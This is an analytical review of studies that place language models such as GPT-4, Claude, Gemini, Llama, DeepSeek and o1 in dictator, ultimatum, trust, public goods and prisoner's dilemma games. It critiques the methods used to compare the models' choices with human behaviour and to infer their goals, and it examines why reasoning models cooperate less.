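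GPT-4 never lost as an ultimatum proposer because it always offered half, the most common human offer. The choice more common among humans wins each comparison, so GPT-4 tied with the 33.9% of students who also offered half and beat the rest.

A program can do well on this test by always making the students' most common choice. As a dictator, GPT-4 lost to the 33.9% of students who had picked a more common amount than $50, almost certainly those who gave nothing. A program that always kept the whole $100 would therefore win about two thirds of the time and never lose, which is a better record than GPT-4's. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that always defected would win 45.1% of the time and tie otherwise. A program that copied the students perfectly, cooperating in 45.12% of its games, would win only 24.8% of the time and lose just as often, the same as a random student. So a model can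 do better than people on this test only if its distribution of choices differs from theirs.

The Wasserstein distance, a measure of distributional fit, gives quite different results from the Turing test. It is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another, with each share of choices moved weighted by how far it moves. For a dictator who always makes the same choice, it is the average distance between that choice and the human ones. With the shares from Engel's collection of dictator experiments, and assuming again that everyone who gave some other amount gave less than half, a player who always gives half is about $27 away from the human distribution, and one who always gives nothing is about $28 away. The two fit about equally badly, but the player who always gives half loses a third of its Turing test comparisons, while the one who always gives nothing never loses.

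The two measures also gave different results in practice. Saxena and colleagues compared language models with decision models across seven roles in five of the MobLab games. Decision models are a newer kind of AI model that assigns a probability to each option on a fixed list instead of writing text. The leading decision models were significantly closer to the human distribution than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons by Wasserstein distance. But the language models were better at matching the most common human choice, which is what the Turing test rewards.

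*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) nevertheless cites the 2024 study as evidence that GPT-4 reproduces human distributions across trust, fairness and cooperation games, a claim the study's test cannot support. This reading is somewhat understandable, because the study's abstract describes GPT-4 as "statistically indistinguishable from a random human." That description is loose, since GPT-4 cooperates twice as often as people do in the study's results. The lead author, Qiaozhu Mei, was more careful in an interview for the University of Michigan School of Information's *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), saying that the model's preferences are much narrower than the human distribution.

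The Turing test also favors choices that many people make, whereas a choice earns many bits of optimization if few people do at least as well by the chosen ordering. GPT-4 always chose an even split of $50 in both games, so its share of ties should be about the share of students who did the same, which is 20.6% for dictators and 33.9% for proposers. Ranked by equality, that split scores 2.3 bits in the dictator game and 1.6 bits in the ultimatum game. GPT-4 therefore does better on the Turing test in the ultimatum game, where its score in bits is lower. Passing the test is no evidence of strong optimization, and failing is not much evidence of it either, since a choice can be rare without being good by any plausible goal.

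### Thirty answers from one player

GPT-4's choices were more tightly clustered than the students' in most games. Mei and colleagues caution that a difference between the two distributions is not informative in itself, because the model's distribution shows variation within a single subject, while the students' shows variation between subjects.

If about a third of people keep everything in the dictator game, the chance that 30 randomly drawn people include nobody who does is about one in 200,000. None of GPT-4's 30 sessions included that choice, so they clearly do not resemble a sample of 30 people, but they could easily resemble 30 choices by one person. Someone who believes in equal shares might well give $50 every time, and nobody would call that inhuman. That person would get the same Turing test results as GPT-4, and as an ultimatum proposer would score as more typical of humans than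 the average person does.

The comparison can establish where a model's usual choice falls among people's choices. More sessions make that estimate more precise, but they do not add participants. Thirty sessions each with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 amount to two participants, both from the same company, and a result that holds for both could still be a peculiarity of how OpenAI trained its models that year. The comparison cannot show whether GPT-4 is more consistent than an individual person, because each student made only one choice. Researchers would need people who played the same game many times in separate sessions, without learning from one to the next.

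A chatbot's narrow range of choices matters for some purposes even if it is no narrower than an individual's, because a single chatbot can make or advise on decisions for millions of people. The paper raises the concern that this could reduce the diversity of strategies. In the Michigan interview, Mei named product design, policymaking and education as areas where a model with such narrow preferences would be a poor stand-in for people.

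### Explanations, observers and occupations

The team also changed the wording of some games without changing the payoffs. When the prompt asked GPT-3.5 to explain its choice as a dictator, its average gift rose from $35.20 to $46.20, and its most common gift rose from $30 to $50 (p = 0.002). When the prompt instead added an observer, by saying that a game host hands over the $100, the average gift rose to $41.70. That increase is barely significant (p = 0.046) and may well be due to chance, because the team ran many such comparisons. GPT-4 gave $50 in all of these versions.

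A player who maximizes a fixed function of the payoffs has no reason to change its gift by $11 when asked to explain it. GPT-3.5's usual gift of $30 is therefore hard to interpret as the best choice under any stable goal about money. However, the request may change how the model arrives at its answer, if it writes out reasons before it names an amount. The request also had no clear effect in the ultimatum game, where GPT-3.5 as proposer offered slightly less when it had to explain itself, a difference well within chance.

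To test the effect of occupation, the researchers replaced the helpful-assistant prompt with a job title and a list of the job's tasks from a US occupational database. GPT-3.5 gave more as a dictator when it played a public relations specialist, a journalist or an investment fund manager, and less when it played a mathematician. GPT-4 still gave $50 in every occupation, but its answers as an ultimatum responder varied widely. In most sessions, it was willing to accept $1 as a mathematician but demanded $50 as a legislator. According to the paper's appendix, only the mathematician's shift was clearly significant. GPT-4 also demanded more on average when the prompt mentioned the proposer's gender, regardless of which gender it was.

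The roles a model had already played also affected some of its choices. After GPT-4 had played the proposer in the same session, its median demand as a responder fell to $15. Both models invested more in the trust game after playing the banker. GPT-4's offer as a proposer stayed at $50 after it had played the responder.

GPT-4 was therefore very stable in one kind of decision and easy to move in another. In the dictator game, it split the money evenly under every wording tested, which could reflect either a concern for equality or a habit of giving half. Varying the two players' starting amounts could have distinguished between these explanations, but the researchers did not do so. Matthew Jackson, the Stanford economist on the team, said in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better* that it was unclear how the models would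 act in other situations.

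## Five companies' chatbots and the estimate of what they maximize

GPT-4's tendency to give away exactly half might have been specific to OpenAI's training. Xie and colleagues, who include the whole team from the 2024 study, had chatbots from five companies play the same games: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. They collected 50 valid answers per game from each chatbot and compared them with the choices of the same MobLab students. The versions tested date from July 2024 or earlier, before the first reasoning models, so the results are now mostly of historical interest.

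Most of the chatbots, not just OpenAI's, gave $50 as dictators, offered $50 as ultimatum proposers, invested about $50 in the trust game and put $10 of their $20 into the public good. A program that always chose half of the available money would have matched most of them in all four roles. In the prisoner's dilemma, where half is not an option, Llama, Claude and Mistral always cooperated, while GPT-4o cooperated 94% of the time and Gemini 60%.

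Gemini was also the exception among ultimatum proposers. It often offered the responder between $90 and $99, although it split the money evenly in many of its dictator games. Xie and colleagues interpret these offers as unusual altruism. That's possible, but it would be strange for Gemini to become more generous in the ultimatum game and offer far more than a responder would need to accept. Gemini may instead have written down the amount it meant to keep, which would be nearly everything if it reasoned by backward induction. The same number could therefore come from the most generous player in the sample or from one of the most selfish.

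### Distance from people and from each other

The five chatbots' Wasserstein distances from the students ranged from 20.5 (Mistral) to 24.0 (GPT-4o). GPT-4o, Llama, Claude and Mistral were much closer to each other, with distances from 4.5 to 12.5. Gemini was about as far from the other four (19.6 to 23.3) as from the students (22.2).

I would not conclude much from this about whether chatbots are inhuman.

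The distance depends heavily on how narrow a distribution is. For example, two people who always gave half in the dictator game would be at distance zero from each other but far from the human distribution.

Newer versions of the same chatbot gave less varied answers. The January 2024 checkpoint of GPT-4 made more concentrated choices than older ones, except in a game about risk. Its distance from people was 25.5, compared with 20.4 for the June 2023 checkpoint. For GPT-3.5, the distance rose from 17.2 to 19.0 between the same two dates. The June 2023 checkpoint of GPT-3.5 was the closest to people of all 17 models in the study, probably because its answers varied more. Smaller models in the Llama 3 and Claude 3 families gave more varied answers than larger ones.

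Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with a partly different set of models. They collected 100 answers per role from a later version of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and compared them with the same student data. GPT-4o gave $50 in every dictator game and accepted as little as $1 in every ultimatum game. DeepSeek always contributed half to the public good. The standard deviation of choices, as a share of the available range, averaged 0.03 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for GPT-4o, 0.11 for Qwen, 0.22 for Llama and 0.23 for the students.

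Llama's answers were almost as varied as those of thousands of people, but they differed from the human answers, and Llama failed the Turing test in two of the five roles. When Wang and colleagues replaced the open question with a list of 21 options, average choices changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role.

### Fitting a payoff weight

The distances show how the chatbots' choices differ from people's, but not what goal, if any, the choices serve. Mei and colleagues tried to infer the goal, and Xie and colleagues reused their method. It assumes that a player cares about some mixture of their own payoff S and the partner's payoff P:

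U_b = [b × S^r + (1 − b) × P^r]^(1/r)

The payoff weight b runs from 0 (purely selfless) to 1 (purely selfish). The exponent r determines how the two payoffs combine. With r = 1, utility is a weighted average, so a dollar adds the same utility however much its recipient already has. With r = 1/2, a dollar adds more utility when it goes to someone who has little, so the formula favors balanced outcomes.

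For each value of b, the researchers work out the expected payoffs of every possible choice against a partner drawn at random from the students. The best response is the choice with the highest utility. They then calculate how far the utility of the player's actual choice falls below that maximum, as a fraction of the maximum, and average the squares of these shortfalls over all the player's choices. The estimate is the b with the smallest average.

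If b = 1, a dictator who always gives $50 gets a utility of 50, while the best response, keeping everything, has a utility of 100. The shortfall is one half, and the squared error is 0.25. If b = 0.6, keeping everything is still best, but its utility is only 60, while giving $50 still has a utility of 50. The shortfall is then one sixth, and the squared error is about 0.03.

These are the errors averaged across games, with r = 1:

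| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.6 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

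Both studies report a best-fitting b of 0.5 for the chatbots and 0.6 for people. This difference is small. The researchers tried b only in steps of 0.1, and moving from 0.5 to 0.6 leaves the error unchanged to two decimals for five of the seven chatbots and changes it by only 0.01 for people. Both studies use the same human data, so the second does not independently confirm the human figure.

Xie and colleagues describe a low error as optimization efficiency, and by this standard the chatbots are better than people at maximizing the partner's payoff. Part of that advantage comes from squaring the shortfall, which favors consistent players. At b = 0, a dictator who always gives half has an error of 0.25, while one who gives everything half the time and nothing otherwise has an error of 0.5, although both give $50 on average.

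### Games in which every choice fits

With r = 1 and b = 0.5, utility is half of the two players' combined payoff. In the dictator game, the combined payoff is always $100, so every split has a utility of 50 and an error of zero. A program that picked its gifts at random would therefore get an estimate of b = 0.5 and a perfect fit.

The same happens to the banker in the trust game, who divides a fixed total. It also happens in the public goods game, even though contributions there increase the group's income. Each dollar contributed costs the player 50 cents and gives each of the other three players 50 cents, but the formula includes only one partner, so the loss and the gain cancel out. This matches the payoffs that Mei and colleagues report, where a player's own profit and one partner's profit add up to $18.08 for both the students and GPT-4, although GPT-4 contributed more.

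In the prisoner's dilemma, the choice has a small effect on the pair's combined earnings. Against a random student, cooperating earns the pair $745 on average and defecting earns it $645, so even a player who always defects has an error of only 0.02 at b = 0.5. A weight of 0.5 therefore fits nearly any behavior almost perfectly in four of the seven roles, which pulls the average toward 0.5 for every player, human or not.

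The investor's role in the trust game is a better test of the 2024 study's summary that chatbots act as if they maximize the average of both players' payoffs. An investor with that goal would invest all $100, because the experimenter triples it. The chatbots mostly invested half, which leaves them a third short of the best utility and gives an error of 0.11. The summary therefore fits worst where the goal implies a specific choice.

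Mei and colleagues acknowledge that at b = 0.5 the linear formula (r = 1) gives the same value however the players divide a total. A dictator who keeps everything therefore fits as well as one who shares, so the low error there can't show that chatbots emphasize fairness, although Xie and colleagues take it as a sign that they do.

Setting r = 1/2 fixes this problem. At b = 0.5, an even split has a utility of (0.5 × √50 + 0.5 × √50)² = 50, while keeping everything has a utility of (0.5 × √100)² = 25 and so an error of 0.25. The estimate is still imprecise, because a dictator who always gives half has an error that rounds to zero for any b between 0.4 and 0.6.

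A weight of 0.7 best fits human choices in the dictator game with r = 1/2. A player who maximized that utility would give about $15.50. But human gifts cluster at a few amounts, so the estimate is mainly a compromise between groups of people who behave differently.

### Even splits that count as selfish

In the ultimatum game with r = 1, pure selfishness best fits the students and most chatbots. An even offer earns a proposer nearly the most possible, because many students reject low offers. Llama's error as a proposer is 0.00 for every weight from 0.6 to 1. Giving $50 therefore leads to an estimated weight of 0.5 when a chatbot is the dictator, but is compatible with pure selfishness when it is the proposer.

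The chatbot's goals may still have been the same in both games. With r = 1/2, a single weight of 0.5 accounts for GPT-4's even splits in both games with errors that round to zero, and a habit of giving half would also account for them.

For responders, accepting every offer is best for both players, so it is the best response at every value of b and reveals nothing about the weight. Rejecting a low offer costs the proposer much more than the responder, and under the formula, only a lack of concern for the proposer can explain it. Llama 3.1 405B demanded $50, which Xie and colleagues describe as fair, yet its error falls from 0.41 at b = 0 to 0.14 at b = 1. A responder who rejects unequal offers on principle gets the same estimate as one who only wants money, because the formula has no term for inequality or punishment.

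Xie and colleagues also score each player's inconsistency by how much the error curves differ from game to game. With r = 1, the students scored 0.114 and the chatbots scored between 0.108 (Mistral) and 0.143 (Claude). These scores are hard to interpret because even a perfectly consistent player would not score zero. For example, a purely selfish player would keep everything as a dictator but offer about half in the ultimatum game, so its error at b = 0 would be 1 in the first game and about 0.29 in the second.

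### When giving has a price

Varying the cost of giving reveals more about a player's goal than repeating one game. Wang and colleagues had each of their four models divide 100 points between itself and another player in 25 rounds, with points converting into money at different rates for the two players. They calculated a standard index of how consistent the choices were with maximizing some utility function, where 1 means fully consistent. GPT-4o scored 0.994, DeepSeek 0.999, Qwen 0.994 and Llama 0.968, while averages in comparable human experiments range from 0.860 to 0.967.

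A high score is only limited evidence of a goal. A player who ignores the exchange rates and gives each side half of the points in every round also scores 1, because those choices match the ones that maximize the product of the two payoffs. The small models' consistency also depended on the format. When all 25 decisions were in one prompt, Llama's score fell to 0.756 and Qwen's to 0.889, while GPT-4o's and DeepSeek's hardly changed.

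### A formula with fixed sharpness

Both studies of the MobLab games also estimated b in another way, with a multinomial logit model. It does not assume that players always choose the best option, only that they choose better options more often. The probability of choosing option k is

Pr(k) = exp(U_b(k)) / Σ exp(U_b(j)),

where the sum runs over all available options j. An option with one more unit of utility is always e, or about 2.7, times as likely. The formula therefore fixes how sharply players respond to differences in utility, and b has to account for everything else.

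In the dictator game with r = 1, each additional dollar given multiplies the probability by exp(1 − 2b), so the estimate depends only on the average gift. GPT-4o's estimate is 0.500, with a confidence interval from 0.495 to 0.505. Despite this narrow interval, the estimate describes GPT-4o's choices very poorly. At b = 0.5, the formula predicts that all 101 whole-dollar gifts are equally likely, but GPT-4o nearly always gives $50.

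With r = 1/2 and b = 0.5, the predicted gifts center on $50, with a standard deviation of about $10. A chatbot that gives exactly $50 every time is much more consistent than that, and the formula has no parameter that could account for this consistency.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how this distorts the payoff weight b. Against a random student, cooperating instead of defecting costs a player $300 on average and gives the partner an extra $400. The log odds of cooperation are therefore 400 × (1 − b) − 300 × b, or 400 − 700b. The students cooperated 45% of the time, which gives b = 0.572, and GPT-4 cooperated 92% of the time, which gives b = 0.568. Both values match the published estimates. A difference of 47 percentage points in cooperation therefore changes b by only 0.004.

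If the same payoffs were written in hundreds of dollars, the log odds would be 4 − 7b. The same cooperation rates would then give b = 0.60 for the students and 0.23 for GPT-4, which would make GPT-4 appear strongly altruistic. Dividing the payoffs by 100 is equivalent to assuming that players respond a hundred times less sharply to a dollar.

A player who cooperates 92% of the time could thus care a lot about the partner but follow that preference rather loosely, or care only slightly more than the students do and follow it very consistently. The logit estimate can't separate what a player wants from how strongly it pursues it, and a measure of optimization needs the latter. More recent work, such as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), adds a parameter for precision.

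The formula doesn't give a finite measure of certainty for perfect consistency either. For the three chatbots that always cooperated, the fit keeps improving as b falls toward 0, yet the published estimate is 0.566. Presumably the fitting procedure smoothed the data or stopped early.

### Guilt and envy

Economists often use a different formula, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, that includes inequality directly. A player's utility is their own payoff, minus α for every dollar they are behind the other player and β for every dollar they are ahead. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, call α envy and β guilt, and estimated both for language models in the ultimatum game.

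Under this formula, each dollar a dictator gives away reduces the inequality by $2, so the dictator prefers to give if β is greater than 0.5. Such a dictator gives exactly half, and one with a β below 0.5 gives nothing. An even split therefore implies a β of at least 0.5, but β could be 0.51 or 5, so the split is again weak evidence of how strongly the dictator cares about inequality.

Ross and colleagues tested nine models with sums from $2 to $10 and asked each to calculate what both players would receive. They analyzed only the six that usually got this right, and concluded that the models' responses mostly showed more guilt and less envy than people's. Asking Gemini to do the same calculation would have helped to explain its offers of $90 to $99.

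The envy result is plausible, since most of the models accepted low offers. If a responder with envy weight α is indifferent between accepting and rejecting an offer of s out of P dollars, then s − α(P − 2s) = 0, so α = s/(P − 2s). But whole-dollar offers make this estimate crude. The formula gives an α of 0.125 for a responder who accepts $1 out of $10 and an α of 1 for one who accepts $1 out of $3, though both may accept any positive offer and have no envy.

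The guilt result has a more serious problem, because Ross and colleagues set β to 1 minus the share that the proposer offers, so the guilt estimate falls as offers rise. GPT-3.5 made the highest average offer of any model, 62%, and therefore has the lowest β, 0.38. GPT-4 offered 46%, which gives a β of 0.54. A proposer who offered only $1 out of $10 would get 0.9.

The formula would make sense for a task that finds the amount s at which a player is indifferent between having all P dollars while the other player has nothing and both having s dollars. At that point P − βP = s, so β = 1 − s/P. An ultimatum offer is not such a choice, and it may reflect fear of rejection instead of guilt.

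*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) reports similar values for Google's Gemma 7B, with guilt at 0.54 and envy at 0.45. It gives typical human values of 0.2 to 0.3 for guilt and 0.6 to 1.0 for envy. Gemma accepted almost any positive offer, so its envy estimate is probably too high, and its guilt estimate appears to come from the same formula.

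Dictator games avoid the problem of rejection because the recipient has to accept the split. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) estimated the Fehr–Schmidt parameters from such games and found that most models favored equal splits and were more averse to inequality than people typically are. But the models moved toward maximizing their own payoff when the prompt hid the social context.

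Comparing a model's behavior in the two games also helps separate generosity from fear of rejection. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten newer models this way. Only five of them offered more when the responder could refuse, and four were consistently more generous than human proposers.

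## Reasoning models that keep more for themselves

In the dictator game, most chat models of 2023 and 2024 gave away half of the money. The first reasoning models gave away less, and some almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in six games. Its title comes from a 2012 study by David Rand and colleagues, in which people who decided faster contributed more to a public good. Psychologists still debate what that study shows.

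### Four pairs of models

The pairs came from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. Anthropic's pair was a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking off and on. Each of the other pairs was two separate models released close together, which Li and Shirado assume share training data and algorithms. Each model played each game 100 times.

In the dictator game, the dictator had 100 points to divide. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either kept 100 points or gave them to the partner, who received double. Two cooperators earned 200 each and two defectors 100 each, while a lone defector earned 300 and left the cooperator with nothing. In the public goods game, four players each contributed all of their 100 points or none, and the doubled total was split evenly, so each contribution of 100 points returned only 50 to the contributor. The prompts set no goal. They described everything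 else, including "preferable strategies, trust level, and future interaction", as uncertain.

| | Share given as dictator (mean ± standard deviation) | Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in the public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.496 ± 0.040 | 95 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.420 ± 0.183 | 16 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.473 ± 0.102 | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.297 ± 0.188 | 3 | 2 |
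| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.488 ± 0.043 | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.276 ± 0.042 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.410 ± 0.096 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.321 ± 0.054 | 96 | 93 |

The reasoning version gave less as dictator in all four pairs, but cooperation fell sharply only in the OpenAI and Google pairs. DeepSeek-V3 already defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, so R1 could not cooperate much less. Claude's cooperation barely changed in either dilemma, although its average gift fell by 9 points.

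Li and Shirado also compared answers with and without reasoning in the same model, GPT-4o. In the public goods game, its cooperation rate was 0.96 without a chain of thought. The rate fell by about 60% when the model wrote out five or six steps, and was 0.33 with 15 steps. In another condition, GPT-4o answered normally, then had to reflect, consider the outcomes and answer again, which reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

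At least some of the gap between GPT-4o and o1 therefore probably comes from reasoning rather than other differences in their training. However, a request to reconsider may suggest to a model that its first answer was wrong. Asking for reasons also doesn't always make a model less generous. GPT-3.5 gave more as dictator when Mei and colleagues asked it to explain its choice.

### Where the choices fall among people

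R1 gives 27.6 points on average, nearly the same as the human average of about 28. But the standard deviation of its gifts is only 4.2 points, whereas the shares in Engel's collection imply at least 25 for people. Most of R1's gifts must have been between about 20 and 35 points, and few people give amounts in that range.

The spread of o1's gifts is closer to the human one. It gave nothing in 16 of 100 trials, and its mean and standard deviation match what they would be if it gave exactly half in the other 84. Both are among the most common human choices, although people give nothing far more often than o1 does and half far less often.

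R1 and o1 differ in the calculated Turing test, in which the choice more common among people wins. If every amount R1 gave is less common than an even split, R1 would lose to everyone who gave nothing or half, who make up 53% of Engel's dictators. o1 would lose only 30% of its comparisons. By Wasserstein distance, the two models are about equally far from people, at roughly 20 points each, because R1's gifts lie near the middle of the human range. GPT-4o is about 27 points away.

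All four reasoning models still gave about as much as the average person or more in the dictator game. When gifts are ranked by the dictator's own payoff, o1 averages 0.3 bits and R1 between 0.6 and 1.5, while a randomly drawn person averages 0.7 to 0.9.

In the prisoner's dilemma, R1 defected every time, which gave it the highest possible score by own payoff. If 37% of people cooperate, a defection scores 0.67 bits and a random person averages 0.42, so R1 beat the human average by only 0.25 bits.

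### Public goods with rewards and fines

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding. But groups earned less the more copies of o1 they contained, from an average of 3,932 points with four copies of GPT-4o to 740 with four copies of o1.

Human groups often prevent this kind of decline by punishing free riders. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether models do the same, using a design from a 2006 experiment with people. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round:

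1. Each agent joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed sanctions.
2. Each agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The group's total was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members.
3. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens. They could keep these or spend them on other members, and each token spent either gave the target 1 token or took away 3.

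If everyone contributed everything, each agent earned 52 tokens per round, against 40 if nobody contributed. The prompts again set no goal.

| | Average contribution, out of 20 | Contributed 5 or less | Chose the sanctioning group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | near 0% by the end | 93% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
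| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

Every reasoning model contributed less than any of the non-reasoning models. The reasoning models were also further from people, who ended up contributing nearly everything in this game. In the dictator game, by contrast, reasoning moved models toward the human average.

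The three o3-mini rows complicate the paper's conclusion that reasoning undermines cooperation. They cover three levels of reasoning effort, and the model's average contribution rose with effort. This is weak evidence, since the high setting was run only once (as was o1-preview) and also produced more free riding than the other two.

The agents also had to justify their decisions. In one example, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff, while Llama wrote about maximizing both the project's earnings and its own. Across the experiment, agents in groups where cooperation collapsed cited equilibrium strategies and free riding more often, while those in increasingly cooperative groups gave more arguments for cooperation. The stated goals differ, though written justifications may not reflect what actually produced a choice.

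### Newer models

Later comparisons show a smaller effect or none. Affonso tested three pairs of models, each with a thinking and a non-thinking version, in ten cooperation games. Turning on thinking changed the cooperation rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 39.8% to 39.3% and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 28.5% to 26.5%, both within the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated somewhat more than V3 (36.6% against 31.0%). In all three pairs, the thinking version scored higher in games that require several steps of strategic thought. Affonso's games were mostly repeated, which gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, so these rates don't contradict the one-shot results.

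*The Memory Curse* (2026) also compares the same models with and without written reasoning in repeated dilemmas. Reasoning made cooperation fall further when the models could see a long history of play, because they retaliated for old defections. But some models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, often cooperated every time in the simpler games, with or without reasoning.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had two generations of models play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which all reason, cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds. The older models without reasoning ranged from 43% (GPT-4o) to 57% (Claude 3.5). The reasoning models were therefore no less cooperative overall, but they were very selective. They cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous partner and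 in 18% with an exploitative one.

### Stronger optimization or a different goal

Reasoning could lower cooperation by strengthening optimization, so that the model has the same goal but finds and chooses the best option more reliably. Alternatively, reasoning could change which goal the model infers from the prompt. Without a stated goal, GPT-4o might treat the task as a question about sharing, while o1 might treat it as a contest for points.

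The dictator game results favor a change of goal as the explanation, rather than an improved ability to maximize points. A model doesn't need a chain of thought to see that keeping all 100 points earns the most. GPT-4o gave exactly half in 99 of 100 trials, whereas a model trying weakly to maximize its own points would more likely have given various small amounts.

The reasoning models don't look like strong maximizers of their own points either. o1 kept everything in only 16 of 100 dictator games, and it cooperated somewhat more in the public goods game when it had more points to contribute, although it always lost half of what it contributed. R1 never cooperated in either dilemma, but it often gave up points to punish others, which a player who cared only about their own points would never do. When a partner had failed to return a favor, R1 gave up 6 points to take 30 from the partner in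 79 of 100 trials. It did the same in all 100 trials in which one stranger had taken points from another.

A change in what the model expects from its partner could also explain o1's choices. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, a player with no envy and just enough guilt to give half as dictator cooperates in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma only if the partner is at least about 67% likely to cooperate. o1 could therefore have a preference for equality in both games and still defect in the prisoner's dilemma because it estimates a lower chance that its partner will cooperate.

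The prompting experiment with GPT-4o is also consistent with a change of goal. The last step in the five-step reasoning chain that Li and Shirado describe was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. The prompt had not asked for self-interest, so the model added that aim while reasoning.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by taking one model, varying how much it reasons, and telling it in different sessions to maximize its own points, its partner's points or equality. If reasoning strengthens optimization, more reasoning should bring choices closer to the best option under every goal. If reasoning mainly changes the goal, the gap should appear only when the prompt doesn't specify one. The games would have to be hard enough for a model to fail without reasoning.

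*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran part of this test by telling models to maximize their own points in four one-shot dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time, with or without reasoning, and so did a small Qwen model without reasoning. This fits the change-of-goal explanation, but even a weak optimizer could find the selfish choice in most of these dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues also suspect that developers now train all models on written reasoning, in which case switching reasoning off would not remove the influence of that training.

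The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of these games. In some cases it identified the action that was always better but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable". This is weak optimization in the ordinary sense, because the goal was explicit and the model had identified how to reach it.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) gave models a shared goal. Ten copies of a model had to exchange information to complete tasks and were told to maximize the revenue of the whole system. Sending information cost nothing. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When software answered all requests automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could handle the rest of the task. When software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%.

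o3's failure to share suggests that reasoning doesn't make models better at pursuing every goal they are given. But reasoning alone doesn't explain the failure, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons and reached 79% on the full task and 99% when it only had to answer requests.

There is also evidence that reasoning strengthens optimization. De Melo and colleagues had older models and newer reasoning models play a harmony game, in which cooperating is best for each player and for the pair. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the reasoning models always cooperated. Greater selfishness cannot explain this difference, because the older models also lowered their own payoffs when they failed to cooperate. The newer models kept an advantage when the researchers reduced their thinking budget, so some of the improvement may come from training rather than from reasoning during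 the game.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) found signs of both effects in decisions that mostly involve no partner, such as choosing between a sure sum and a gamble. Thinking made models' choices more consistent with the axioms of rational choice. When the instructions set no goal, thinking models also defaulted to maximizing expected gains. A model that behaved the same way in an economic game would adopt a selfish goal and pursue it more consistently.

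Differences between reasoning models are harder to attribute to how strongly they optimize. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, defecting in the last round against a generous partner earned 7 points instead of 5, and the partner could no longer retaliate. GPT-5.2 always defected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, but only sometimes if it had a bad one. All three models had played the harmony game perfectly, and comparing 7 with 5 is no harder, so they probably had different goals.

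## Cooperation in 25 models across companies and generations

Most of the studies so far compared a few models in a few games, so it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the model itself, its company or its generation. Affonso had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

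### Who played whom

Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave this number in advance. The letters for the two options came from one of six pairs, and their order changed at random, so that a model's bias toward a letter or the first option would average out.

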